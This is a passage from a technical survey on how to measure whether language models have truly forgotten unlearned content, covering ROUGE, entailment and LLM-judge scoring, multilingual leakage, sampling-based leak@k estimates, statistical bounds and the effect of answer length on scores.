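Many of the reference answers for KnowMem are short phrases. For instance, when the question is what Aunt Petunia tells her son in a Harry Potter novel, the answer is that there's more in the frying pan. Short answers contain less of the filler that gave the Lisbon sentence its score of 0.89. If the answer is a single word, such as a year, recall is either 0 or 1.

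KnowMem depends heavily on which questions the evaluator asks. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) estimate that MUSE's 100 questions cover 0.8 per cent of the facts in the news forget set and 7.1 per cent of those in the novels. They used a program to extract facts as triples, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School", and had a language model write roughly four questions for each fact, which gave 69,609 questions on the news and 111,855 on the novels. They report finding about a thousand times as many cases of remaining knowledge as before. Much of that increase must come from asking roughly 700 to 1,100 times as many questions, but it still shows how much a set of 100 can leave untested.

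Before writing the questions, Jiang and colleagues removed every fact that also appeared in the retain set, which was about a third of the facts in each corpus. Leaving the shared facts in raised the ROUGE score from 19.7 to 26.1 per cent, so part of what looks like failed unlearning is knowledge the model was meant to keep. The filter removes only exact duplicates of a triple, and Jiang and colleagues call it an approximation.

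### Embeddings and entailment

Embedding similarity replaces words with vectors. An encoder, a separate model, turns the output and the reference answer into vectors u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Embedding similarity allows for synonyms and different word order, but it is less suited to checking a single fact. "Born in Porto" and "born in Lisbon" share a topic and structure, so an encoder that places related texts close together will probably give them a high similarity. The metric may therefore produce the same false positive as ROUGE-L.

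An entailment model addresses this more directly. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, use the model's output as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis:

entailment score = (1/|D|) Σ 1{ f(q) entails a }

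The score is abbreviated ES but is unrelated to Extraction Strength, which shares the abbreviation. An accurate entailment model would label the Lisbon sentence a contradiction and the refusals neutral, so the targeted content would count as gone in all of them.

The label for "He comes from Porto" is harder to predict. The sentence doesn't name Tamboro, and a person can come from a city without having been born there. Putting the question in front of the output would solve the first problem but not the second.

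Long reference answers are harder to score by entailment. One TOFU answer says that an author's parents were a mechanic and a florist, then adds that these contrasting jobs gave him a unique blend of perspectives. An output that names only the two professions reveals the private fact but does not entail the added remark, so a strict entailment model would label it neutral. Swapping premise and hypothesis would catch this case, but it would also count "Tamboro was born in a city" as a match, because that sentence follows from the reference answer even though it reveals nothing.

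Jiang and colleagues count an answer as a leak if it has a ROUGE recall of 1 or a positive result from an entailment model. On their deduplicated questions, the entailment score was 32.4 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for ROUGE. Shared facts raised the entailment score to 35.2 per cent, a smaller increase than for ROUGE.

### A language model as judge

The most flexible method is to give a second language model the reference answer and the output, usually with the question, and ask whether the two convey the same information. The evaluator then reports the share of "yes" verdicts or the mean numerical rating. A competent judge can recognise that "He comes from Porto" answers the question, that "Lisbon" is wrong and that a refusal discloses nothing. It can also ignore incidental details in the reference answer, provided the prompt specifies which fact matters.

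Two experiments that used judges found content where ROUGE-L gave low scores or none.

### Spurious unlearning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, use the term "spurious unlearning" for cases where the metrics suggest that a model has forgotten content but it still expresses that content in other words. They unlearned a tenth of the TOFU authors from Meta's small model Llama 3.2 1B. One question was which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, and the reference answer was English, because she wants to reach a global audience. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), the model still replied that she mainly writes in English, although the probability of the reference answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20.

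Gradient ascent again caused a general collapse. Probability, ROUGE-L and an inverted Truth Ratio all fell to 0.00, and the model wrote the word "always" repeatedly. In further tests, Llama 3.1 8B did the same when asked where the Acropolis is.

Li and colleagues give seven more rephrased answers from the 8B model, with ROUGE-L scores between 0.08 and 0.37. Not all of them are convincing. One question asks how an author's childhood in Taipei inspired his work, and the supposed leak is that the answer mentions Taipei. Another example does the same with Baghdad. A model that had never seen these authors could repeat the city from the question, and it could also guess that Hsiao writes in English. In the clearest case, the unlearned model still produced a book title, "The Village That Vanished", that wasn't in the question. That answer had a ROUGE-L score of 0.36.

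*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by counting an attribute as sensitive only if it appears in the answer but not in the question. Under that rule, the book title would count, but Taipei and Baghdad would not.

A comparison with the retrained reference model gives better evidence. Li and colleagues drew a range of answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and had a judge rate how close they were in meaning to the reference answers. The most probable fifth were the closest. Answers from the NPO model were only slightly less close than that fifth, and considerably closer than answers from the retrained reference model. NPO therefore seems to cause rephrasing generally on this benchmark, although the finding depends on the judge.

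The token-level scores did not show this difference. For their main comparison, Li and colleagues combined Extraction Strength, Exact Memorisation, paraphrased probability and Truth Ratio into one score, where higher values mean more forgetting. With the 1B model and the same share of authors, a version of NPO that also trains on retain data scored 0.58, the same as the retrained reference model.

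Li and colleagues attribute the rephrasing to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when training pushes one answer down, others must rise. Suppose unlearning reduces the probability of the full Tamboro sentence from 0.77 in the original model to 0.05. Much of the freed 0.72 may go to answers that were already likely, such as "He comes from Porto". When Li and colleagues tracked the probabilities during training, gradient ascent and NPO both raised the already likely answers at first. These answers later collapsed with everything else under gradient ascent but stayed high under NPO.

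### Answers in another language

A model's output can also fail to match the reference wording because it is in another language. Hwang and colleagues invented 40 people with seven attributes each, including birthday, country of residence, religion and hobby. They wrote a question and answer in English for each attribute and translated them into German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, for a total of 1,400 pairs. They trained Llama 2 7B, which had learned mainly from English text, and Qwen2 7B, a multilingual model, on all five languages until recall was nearly perfect. Then they applied unlearning to part of the data in English only.

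The scores below are for the forget set after unlearning with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. ChatGPT is the judge and answers yes or no.

| Language of the question | Llama 2: exact match | Llama 2: ROUGE-L | Llama 2: judge | Qwen2: exact match | Qwen2: ROUGE-L | Qwen2: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
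| German | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Russian | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Qwen2 answered in Chinese when questioned in the four languages where it scored zero, so those zeros do not necessarily show complete forgetting. Hwang and colleagues call answering in the wrong language "language confusion". To measure it, they split each answer into runs of three to six words and used a language detector to find the percentage of runs that were not in the language of the question. For Qwen2, this was 100 per cent for English, German and Russian questions and 96 per cent for Korean ones. For Llama 2, it averaged 0.3 per cent.

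ROUGE-L was equally misleading on the retain set. Qwen2 scored between 0.00 and 0.03 there in the same four languages, which would normally mean that unlearning had badly damaged the model. But the judge found the right information in at least 90 per cent of those answers.

The Llama 2 columns show the opposite error. On English questions ROUGE-L is 0.87, but the judge finds the correct fact in only 43 per cent of the answers. The reference answers come from fixed templates, so a model that fills in the wrong attribute still gets most of the words right, as in the Lisbon sentence. Chinese is the exception, probably because of how ROUGE splits Chinese text.

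Hwang and colleagues suspect that the penalty on English words pushes the multilingual model toward equivalent words in another language, which would be a cross-language version of the squeezing effect. Two further results fit this explanation. Llama 3.1, which is also multilingual, tended to answer English questions in Spanish, the language closest to English in its internal representations, as Chinese was in Qwen2's. When the researchers unlearned in all five languages, Qwen2 almost always replied in the language of the question.

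All the forget-set scores from exact match and the judge are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that each language has only 14 forget-set questions, seven about each of two people. One answer would then change the score by 0.07. Random guesses would be right about 20 per cent of the time across the seven attributes, or on roughly three of the 14 questions, because gender has only two possible values in this dataset and religion and education have three each. The judge's score of 0.36 for Russian, or five of 14, is not far above that, but its 0.64 for Korean is much harder to attribute to guessing.

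### Written answers beside multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP avoid the problem of wording because the evaluator only checks which letter the model ranks highest. To test what this leaves out, Fan and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct, using WMDP's biology questions, and compared the models' multiple-choice accuracy with the entailment score of their written answers.

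Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random vector. Its accuracy was 0.27 and NPO's was 0.28, both close to chance, but their entailment scores differed significantly. On one question about a risk of obtaining virus particles, both models chose the same wrong letter. When asked to write the answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model wrote a grammatical fragment unrelated to the question.

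The models' scores for the next token help explain the difference. NPO pushed the scores of all four letters close to zero and made them almost equal, while the model gave its highest scores to meaningless tokens. The wrong letter therefore scored highest of the four, but the model would never have written any of them. RMU kept the scores in their usual range and changed their order.

For methods that train a model to refuse, multiple choice instead understates how well they suppress the content in written answers. These methods were clearly weaker than the others on multiple-choice accuracy, presumably because a model can learn to write "I don't know" while still ranking the correct letter first. Their results varied much more on written answers, where the best of them was direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. Neither result is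 conclusive, because ranking the correct letter first is evidence that a model retains the knowledge, even if its refusals would hide that knowledge from ordinary users.

Fan and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests understate damage to the model's other abilities. NPO and RMU had similar averages on three such tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse on two tests that require the model to write, one on following instructions and one on solving school mathematics problems.

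Although the task was labelled "open question-answering", each prompt on the forget set included two examples in the form "C. tiger", so that the model would reply with one of the options A to D and the entailment model would have a clear answer to assess. The experiment therefore shows whether a model can write the right option when given all four, but not whether it could explain the hazardous fact without being offered the answer.

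### The judge's own errors

A judge's verdicts depend on its prompt. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rate answers from 0 to 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the reference answer. The similarity rating is presented as a test of unlearning, with 0 described as failure and 5 as success, but the prompt also defines 0 as a completely different meaning and 5 as an identical one. These instructions conflict because unlearning succeeds when the meaning differs. Li and colleagues treat high similarity as a sign of remaining content when comparing answers of different probability, but as a sign of success when comparing unlearning methods. Readers can't tell from the prompt which instruction the judge followed.

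The same prompt specifies four decimal places. Nothing suggests that a language model can distinguish a similarity of 2.5864 from one of 2.5865, so differences in the last digits are probably noise. A numerical scale also needs a threshold. If the model replies that Tamboro comes from Portugal, a judge might score the reply 3, and someone has to decide whether a 3 counts as a leak. A yes-or-no judge makes this decision itself, but its threshold is hidden unless the prompt specifies whether partial disclosure counts.

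There is little evidence that judges agree with people on this task. Li and colleagues rely on earlier work about which of two chatbot answers people prefer, which is a different task from spotting one leaked fact. Hwang and colleagues validated their judge against other metrics on Llama 2, where language confusion was rare. In the table above, the judge's scores agree with exact match in four of the five languages and differ by 0.07 in English. This supports using the judge for short facts in fixed templates, where right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart, but it is weaker evidence for paraphrases or partial answers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their study relies heavily on automatic metrics and could miss subtle behaviour that human readers would notice.

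Even a good judge can distort a low leak rate. Let π be the true share of answers that leak, s the share of leaks that the judge catches, and e the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a rate of

r = sπ + e(1 − π)

If 8 of 400 answers leak targeted content, the true leak rate π is 0.02. A judge that catches 95 per cent of leaks (s = 0.95) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean answers (e = 0.05) would flag about 27 answers, of which only 7 or 8 are real leaks. The reported rate r would be 0.068, more than three times the true rate. If people label a random sample of the answers, the evaluator can estimate s and e and correct the reported rate with π = (r − e)/(s − e).

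The risk grows when a judge also guides the unlearning. Cong and colleagues use a verifier, which may be a set of rules, a classifier or a calibrated language model, to detect whether an answer discloses something sensitive. Their method looks for the smallest set of facts whose removal makes the answer pass the verifier, then trains the model to prefer an answer without those facts. Any kind of disclosure that the verifier misses stays in the preferred answers. If the developer then scores the finished model with the same verifier, the score will miss those disclosures too. The final test therefore needs a different judge or human readers.

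## One greedy answer against many sampled answers

In the Tamboro example, the unlearned model's greedy answer is Lisbon, and it would still be Lisbon if Porto's probability were 0 instead of 0.30. Many deployed chatbots sample their answers, however, and users can repeat a question. If a user samples five answers at temperature 1 and each matches the reference sentence up to the city, the chance that at least one names Porto is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

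### How a likely answer stays hidden

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step and not the most probable sequence. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave the model 50 tokens of a training text and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so the output departed from the text and never returned to it. After that token, every remaining correct token ranked first. Top-k sampling, which draws each token from the k most probable, had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the whole passage at k = 40.

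An unlearned model can behave in the same way. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked one what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, a fact from the MUSE news articles, and sampled 500 answers. In the answers that gave the correct price of £45.50, the 4 after the pound sign had an average probability of only 0.18, but once the model had produced that sensitive token, the remaining tokens had averages between 0.64 and 0.86. However, these averages seem to come from only two leaking answers, and some of the rise requires no memory of the price, because almost any model that has written "£45.5" will add a zero.

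Whether sampling reveals a runner-up such as Porto depends on the settings. With top-p at 0.2, the model can draw only Lisbon, because Lisbon's probability of 0.35 already exceeds the cut-off. With top-p at 0.6, it can draw Lisbon or Porto, and Porto's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46. A low temperature may not hide a close runner-up. Setting T to 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, which nearly eliminates the other cities but leaves Porto at 0.32 because it was so close behind Lisbon. If Porto had started at 0.05, the same temperature would have cut it to about 0.00006.

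On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage hardly grew with the number of draws at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but clearly grew at temperature 0.2 with no top-p cut-off. An evaluator who reports that a model passed a sampling test should therefore state the temperature and top-p, since some combinations amount to greedy decoding.

### Scores as distributions

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat the score on a question as a random variable. They sample n answers and score each with a function h that runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (a complete leak). Any of the scores for written text can serve as h. From the n scores they compute upper bounds on leakage without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Each bound fails with probability at most α, its significance level.

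If h gives only 0 or 1 and S of the n answers leak, the bound on the probability that the next answer leaks is

M_bin = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B(1 − α; a, b) is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Statisticians know this as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the leak rate at which S or fewer leaks in n answers would have a probability of only α. When no answer leaks, it simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n). Scholten and colleagues generally draw 1,024 answers and set α to 0.01, so a question without a single leak gets a bound of 0.0045, just under half a per cent.

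For graded scores such as ROUGE-L, they bound the probability that an answer scores above a threshold x:

M_gen(x) = (share of sampled answers that score above x) + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

The added term comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution is likely to stray from the true one. The term equals 0.047 with 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, so this bound cannot fall below 4.7 per cent, about ten times the binary bound for a clean question. But it holds for every threshold at once. An evaluator who can fix one threshold in advance does better by turning the score into a yes or no and using M_bin.

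The same inequality also bounds the mean and standard deviation of the score. With these sample sizes, the bound on the mean is about 0.05 above the sample mean. For use during development, Scholten and colleagues propose the ED score, which is quicker but has no guarantee. It is the sample mean plus twice the sample standard deviation. A model that scores 0.3 on every answer has an ED score of 0.3. A model that leaks everything in a tenth of its answers and nothing in the rest has a lower mean, 0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.3, so its ED score is 0.7.

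Each of these guarantees covers only one question in one wording under one decoding rule, and Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only fixed inputs. Any error in h also affects the bound. If h misses paraphrases, for example, the bound does not cover paraphrased leaks. When an evaluator computes 400 bounds at α = 0.01, up to four can be expected to fail. Dividing α by 400 makes all the bounds hold together with 99 per cent confidence, but raises the bound for a clean question from 0.45 to 1.0 per cent.

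### What sampling found on Harry Potter and TOFU

The paper's clearest result concerns a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Scholten and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have lost the knowledge, but the binary bound exceeded 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. With 1,024 samples, a bound that high requires about 80 leaking answers for each such question, so the leaks were not isolated accidents. The test had no retrained reference model, so it is unknown how many of the leaking answers were guesses.

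On TOFU, with Phi-1.5, Scholten and colleagues compared pairs of unlearning methods that had the same greedy ROUGE-L on a question and found clearly different score distributions over 1,024 sampled answers. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the mean over samples matched the greedy score (0.32 and 0.33), but the standard deviation was considerable. They interpret that spread as substantial leakage. ROUGE-L is weak evidence for this because it also varies with phrasing, and the keyword test on Harry Potter is better evidence.

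To fix this, they add a term to the unlearning loss that lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution on the forget set, so that the model gives nearly the same answer every time. A small term with the opposite effect preserves variety on the retain set. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9. This shrinks the gap between greedy and sampled answers, but it helps only if the answer the model settles on is harmless. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a later benchmark, includes the sampling test among its methods for recovering unlearned knowledge.

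### leak@k

An average over sampled answers can hide leaks that greedy decoding misses. Reisizadeh and colleagues show this for NPO on TOFU, using an entailment score of 0 or 1 for each answer. Under greedy decoding, 19 per cent of the 400 questions leaked. Under sampling, those questions leaked in only 62.4 per cent of answers, while the other 81 per cent, which had not leaked under greedy decoding, leaked in 10.7 per cent of answers. The two changes nearly cancel, so the average leak rate rises only from 19.0 to 20.5 per cent.

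They therefore score the most revealing of k answers. If S₁ … S_k are the scores of k independent answers to a question, then

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

With a yes-or-no score, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers leaks. With ROUGE-L, it is the expected highest score among the k answers, which is not a probability. A benchmark's leak@k is the mean over its questions.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and take the highest score. That is correct on average but varies a lot from run to run. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number n and average the maximum over every possible group of k. For a yes-or-no score with c leaks among the n answers, this average has a simple form:

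estimated leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. If one answer in ten leaks, leak@1 is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, of which 126 avoid the leaking answer, so leak@5 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ would give 0.41, and that shortcut is too low on average.

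For graded scores, the evaluator sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to s_n, sets s₀ to 0 and computes

estimated leak@k = Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k))

Three answers that score 0, 0.2 and 0.8 form three pairs, whose maxima are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The mean of these maxima is 0.6, and the formula gives the same result.

On a single question the estimate is still unstable when k is close to n. With n = 200 and k = 128, a question with no leaks gets 0, a question with one leak gets 0.64, and a question with two gets 0.87. The mean over 400 questions is much steadier. In 25 repetitions with different random seeds, the standard deviation at k = 128 was 0.007. (The paper attributes this test to its own method, RULE-GradDiff, but the mean of 0.83 matches plain gradient difference.)

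### How many clean samples are enough

If each answer to a question leaks with a probability of 0.02, the chance of at least one leak in 64 draws is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 per cent. This calculation does not apply to a benchmark whose average leak rate is 0.02. If 2 per cent of the questions leak every time and the others never do, leak@64 for the benchmark is only 0.02.

If none of 200 answers to a question leaks, the estimate of leak@128 is 0, but the binary bound at 95 per cent confidence still allows a leak rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5 per cent. At that rate, 128 new draws would have about an 85 per cent chance of containing a leak. The true chance may be far lower, but 200 samples aren't enough to establish that. With 1,024 clean answers, the upper limit on this chance falls to 31 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent takes about 7,500 clean answers per question.

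This much sampling is feasible for a small model. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers to each of the 400 TOFU questions in ten minutes and scored them in another thirty. At the same speed, generating and scoring 7,500 answers per question would take about a day.

### Results by benchmark and method

Reisizadeh and colleagues made Llama 3.2 1B unlearn 20 of the 200 authors in TOFU. The table gives entailment scores on the forget set, first for the greedy answer and then for leak@k at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. The last column is the mean entailment score on the retain set, where higher is better.

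| Model | Greedy | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO with entropy term | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
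| LoUK | – | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | – | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | – | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that ranks the forgetting and retaining objectives instead of adding them. LoUK is another recent unlearning method. PMC uses a preference model to select from the model's own answers, then trains the model on the selected ones. NPO leaked slightly more here with the entropy term that Scholten and colleagues proposed than without it. However, the model and sampling settings differ from those in the original experiments, so this doesn't refute the earlier result.

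The original model's scores are surprisingly low for a model trained on these answers. The entailment test may be rejecting correct answers that omit incidental detail. Part of the rise with k may therefore come from having more chances to sample a wording that passes.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that method rankings are almost always the same whatever the temperature, top-p or k, and that these rankings match the greedy one. The table mostly supports this, which is reassuring for older comparisons that used only greedy answers. LoUK is the exception. It leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO on one draw but more on 128. A ranking at k = 1 can therefore be misleading for a model that people will query many times.

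To summarise growth with k, the paper fits the curve

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁) · k^(−γ)

where L_k is leak@k and a larger γ means faster growth. On a single question with leak rate p, the chance of no leak is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. A mixture of questions with very different rates can produce the slower decline in this formula. The fit is close for the original model but poor for LoUK, where it gives 0.29 at k = 8 and 0.52 at k = 128 against measured values of 0.20 and 0.60. LoUK's γ of 0.141 is lower than the reference model's 0.155 and conceals how steeply its leakage rises at the end.

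For Llama 2 7B on the MUSE news questions, scored by ROUGE recall, leak@k rose from 0.23 with one sampled answer to 0.94 with 128 after unlearning with NPO, and from 0.12 to 0.79 with BLUR-NPO. Temperature and top-p both affected leak@k, but top-p had the larger effect.

On WMDP, NPO's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26 per cent for every k and every setting. The NPO model chose a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", 94 per cent of the time when it was offered, and its free answers were mostly gibberish. RMU's leakage, by contrast, grew with k under high-randomness sampling, as measured by both accuracy and a language model's ratings of free answers. The rise in accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because a model guessing at random among four options would have a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of picking the right letter at least once in eight draws.

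### RULE trains on the leaks it finds

Most unlearning methods train on a fixed forget set, so they may suppress one wording and leave others likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which adds the model's own leaks to the forget set. On TOFU, RULE starts with ordinary unlearning, then samples 20 answers to each forget-set question and adds to the forget set those that entail the reference answer. It augments the retain set in a similar way, from five answers per question, and trains for five more epochs. The whole cycle runs three times and takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

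On TOFU, RULE has a leak@128 of 0.041 and the best retain score in the table, but the test favours it in two ways. The entailment model that selects the training examples also scores the result, so leaks that it misses go uncounted. RULE also trains on the TOFU questions used in the evaluation. On MUSE, where Reisizadeh's team kept the training and test questions separate, the gain was much smaller. Starting from BLUR-NPO, RULE reduced leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, while leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

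### Counting the draws for an exact text

When the target is one exact text, the evaluator can calculate the risk without sampling. Hayes and colleagues call a training text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent draws, each prompted with its opening, reproduce the rest at least once with a probability of at least p. Let P be the probability that a single draw does so. Then

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − P)

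The evaluator can compute P from a single teacher-forced pass after adjusting each token's probability for the decoding rule. Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 texts, and the results agreed with the formula. For the passage with a P of 16.2 per cent, 4 draws give an even chance of extraction and 14 give a 90 per cent chance.

They applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, with openings and continuations of 50 tokens each. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the emails, while sampling extracted at most 9.04 per cent across the numbers of draws they considered. The gap was wider for Pythia 12B, at 3.07 against 16.07 per cent. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk of extraction by someone who asks only a few times. If extraction has to succeed with a probability of at least one half, the sampled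 rate for Pythia 2.8B reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 draws. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo 1.3B was easier to extract from at every number of draws n for the same probability p.

None of these models had undergone unlearning, but the calculation works for any target text. In the Tamboro example, the full reference sentence has a probability of 0.25 in the unlearned model and 0.008 in the retrained reference model. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the sentence at least once, an evaluator needs 11 draws from the unlearned model and about 360 from the reference model.

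The calculation covers only one wording, and a model is unlikely to reproduce a long text exactly even when it has memorized it well. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probability of all continuations within a few token edits of the target. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B reproduces the exact text with a probability of 0.14, but the exact text and two close variants have a combined probability of 0.36.

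There are far too many near-copies to score each one, and sampling takes a lot of compute. Detecting a leak rate of 1 per cent with a 5 per cent risk of missing it takes about 300 samples, and estimating a rate of 0.1 per cent reliably takes about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues therefore use beam search, which extends several high-probability continuations in parallel and discards the weakest at each step. Adding the probabilities of the near-copies it finds gives a lower bound on the risk, using about as much compute as 20 samples. A positive bound proves that the model leaks, but a bound of zero doesn't rule out a leak. The search also covers only near-copies, so it would miss "He comes from Porto".

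### Lucky guesses

The most revealing of many sampled answers may be a lucky guess rather than a memorized fact. The correct answer to one MUSE question is 669, the number that will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel in Poland. Under greedy decoding, the models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and BLUR-NPO all gave irrelevant answers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues took the most revealing of 64 sampled answers from each model, all three gave 669. So did the retrained reference model, which was not trained on the source article. A number close to 666 is easy to guess, and the model may also have learned the fact from the retain set, which shares many facts with the MUSE forget set. Producing 669 at least once in 64 samples is therefore not evidence that unlearning failed.

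Running the reference model, which lacks the content, with the same k shows how much luck contributes to the score. On TOFU its leak@128 is 0.622, compared with 0.745 for NPO, so luck could explain most of NPO's score. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the reference model at every k. The paper's claim that existing methods give only an "illusion" of forgetting is therefore too strong for these two, at least on this score. RULE scores 0.041, so far below the reference model that RULE must be suppressing correct guesses too. If a question has only a few possible answers, an observer might identify the suppressed one by elimination.

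Averages can still hide real leaks, because the unlearned model may leak on questions that the reference model never gets right. One TOFU question asks for the main field of Ji-Yeon Park's books, which is leadership. The most revealing of BLUR-NPO's 128 answers named leadership, while the reference model's most revealing answer named psychology. Comparing the models question by question would reveal these cases.

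Without a reference model, evaluators need another control. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares N candidate postcodes from an unlearned model with N random ones and records how close the best in each group comes to the true postcode. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) uses an unrelated text as the control. It takes 500 Pile documents that contain an email address or a telephone number, gives Pythia 6.9B the text just before the address or number, and samples 32 continuations. A document counts as leaking only if the model reproduces the exact address or number there and not after the unrelated text. By this measure, 16.6 per cent of the documents leaked. For email addresses alone, the control reduced the rate from 26.7 to 21.3 per cent. The control excludes strings that the model writes in any context, but not an address that the model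 could work out from a name and a company in the preceding text.

Luck matters much less for long texts, because a model is very unlikely to guess 50 tokens in a row and far more likely to guess a birthplace, a genre or a bus number. Hayes and colleagues repeated their test on 10,000 emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. With 500,000 draws, 0.3 per cent of these emails had at least a 90 per cent chance of being extracted, compared with 4.4 per cent of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection and may have been harder to predict for reasons other than being absent from the training data.

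The right k also depends on whether the person asking can recognise the correct answer. Someone looking for a telephone number can dial each candidate, so one correct answer in 128 may be enough. Someone who asks the unlearned model for Tamboro's birthplace 128 times would get Porto about 38 times and Lisbon about 45 times. With no way to check, they would probably settle on Lisbon.

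## How length changes the score

Lucky guesses matter less when the target text is long, but length also changes scores for reasons that have nothing to do with luck. Evaluators choose four lengths, often without reporting them all:

- The supplied prefix is the part of the target text that the model receives before it starts to write or before scoring begins.
- The reference answer is the text to score against.
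- The permitted output is the number of new tokens the model may write.
- The match span is the amount of text that must agree with the reference before the evaluator counts the content as present.

Researchers usually give these lengths in tokens, although the same sentence can have different token counts in different models.

### Longer reference answers

A longer reference answer has a lower joint probability even when the model predicts every token well. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. At 0.95 per token it is 0.08, and at 0.90 it is 0.005. In each case the correct token ranks first at every position, so greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage, and EM and ES are both 1. An unlearning method that lowered every token's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 would cut the joint probability by seven-eighths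 without changing the greedy output.

A very small joint probability can be strong evidence of memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* counts a 50-token passage as extracted if a single attempt has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of reproducing it. To reach that threshold, a model must give the tokens a geometric mean probability of at least 0.871, which it rarely does on a long passage it has not memorised.

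Length normalisation removes this decline but hides the loss of a single fact. Suppose one of an answer's n tokens carries the fact and has probability p, while each of the others has probability c. Then

length-normalised probability = (p · cⁿ⁻¹)^(1/n) = c · (p/c)^(1/n)

As n grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the score approaches c, however small p is. The table shows this effect for p = 0.001 and c = 0.99, assuming that the fact is the fifth token and every other reference token ranks first.

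| Score | 5-token answer | 20-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fact token | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Joint probability | 0.00096 | 0.00083 | 0.00037 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
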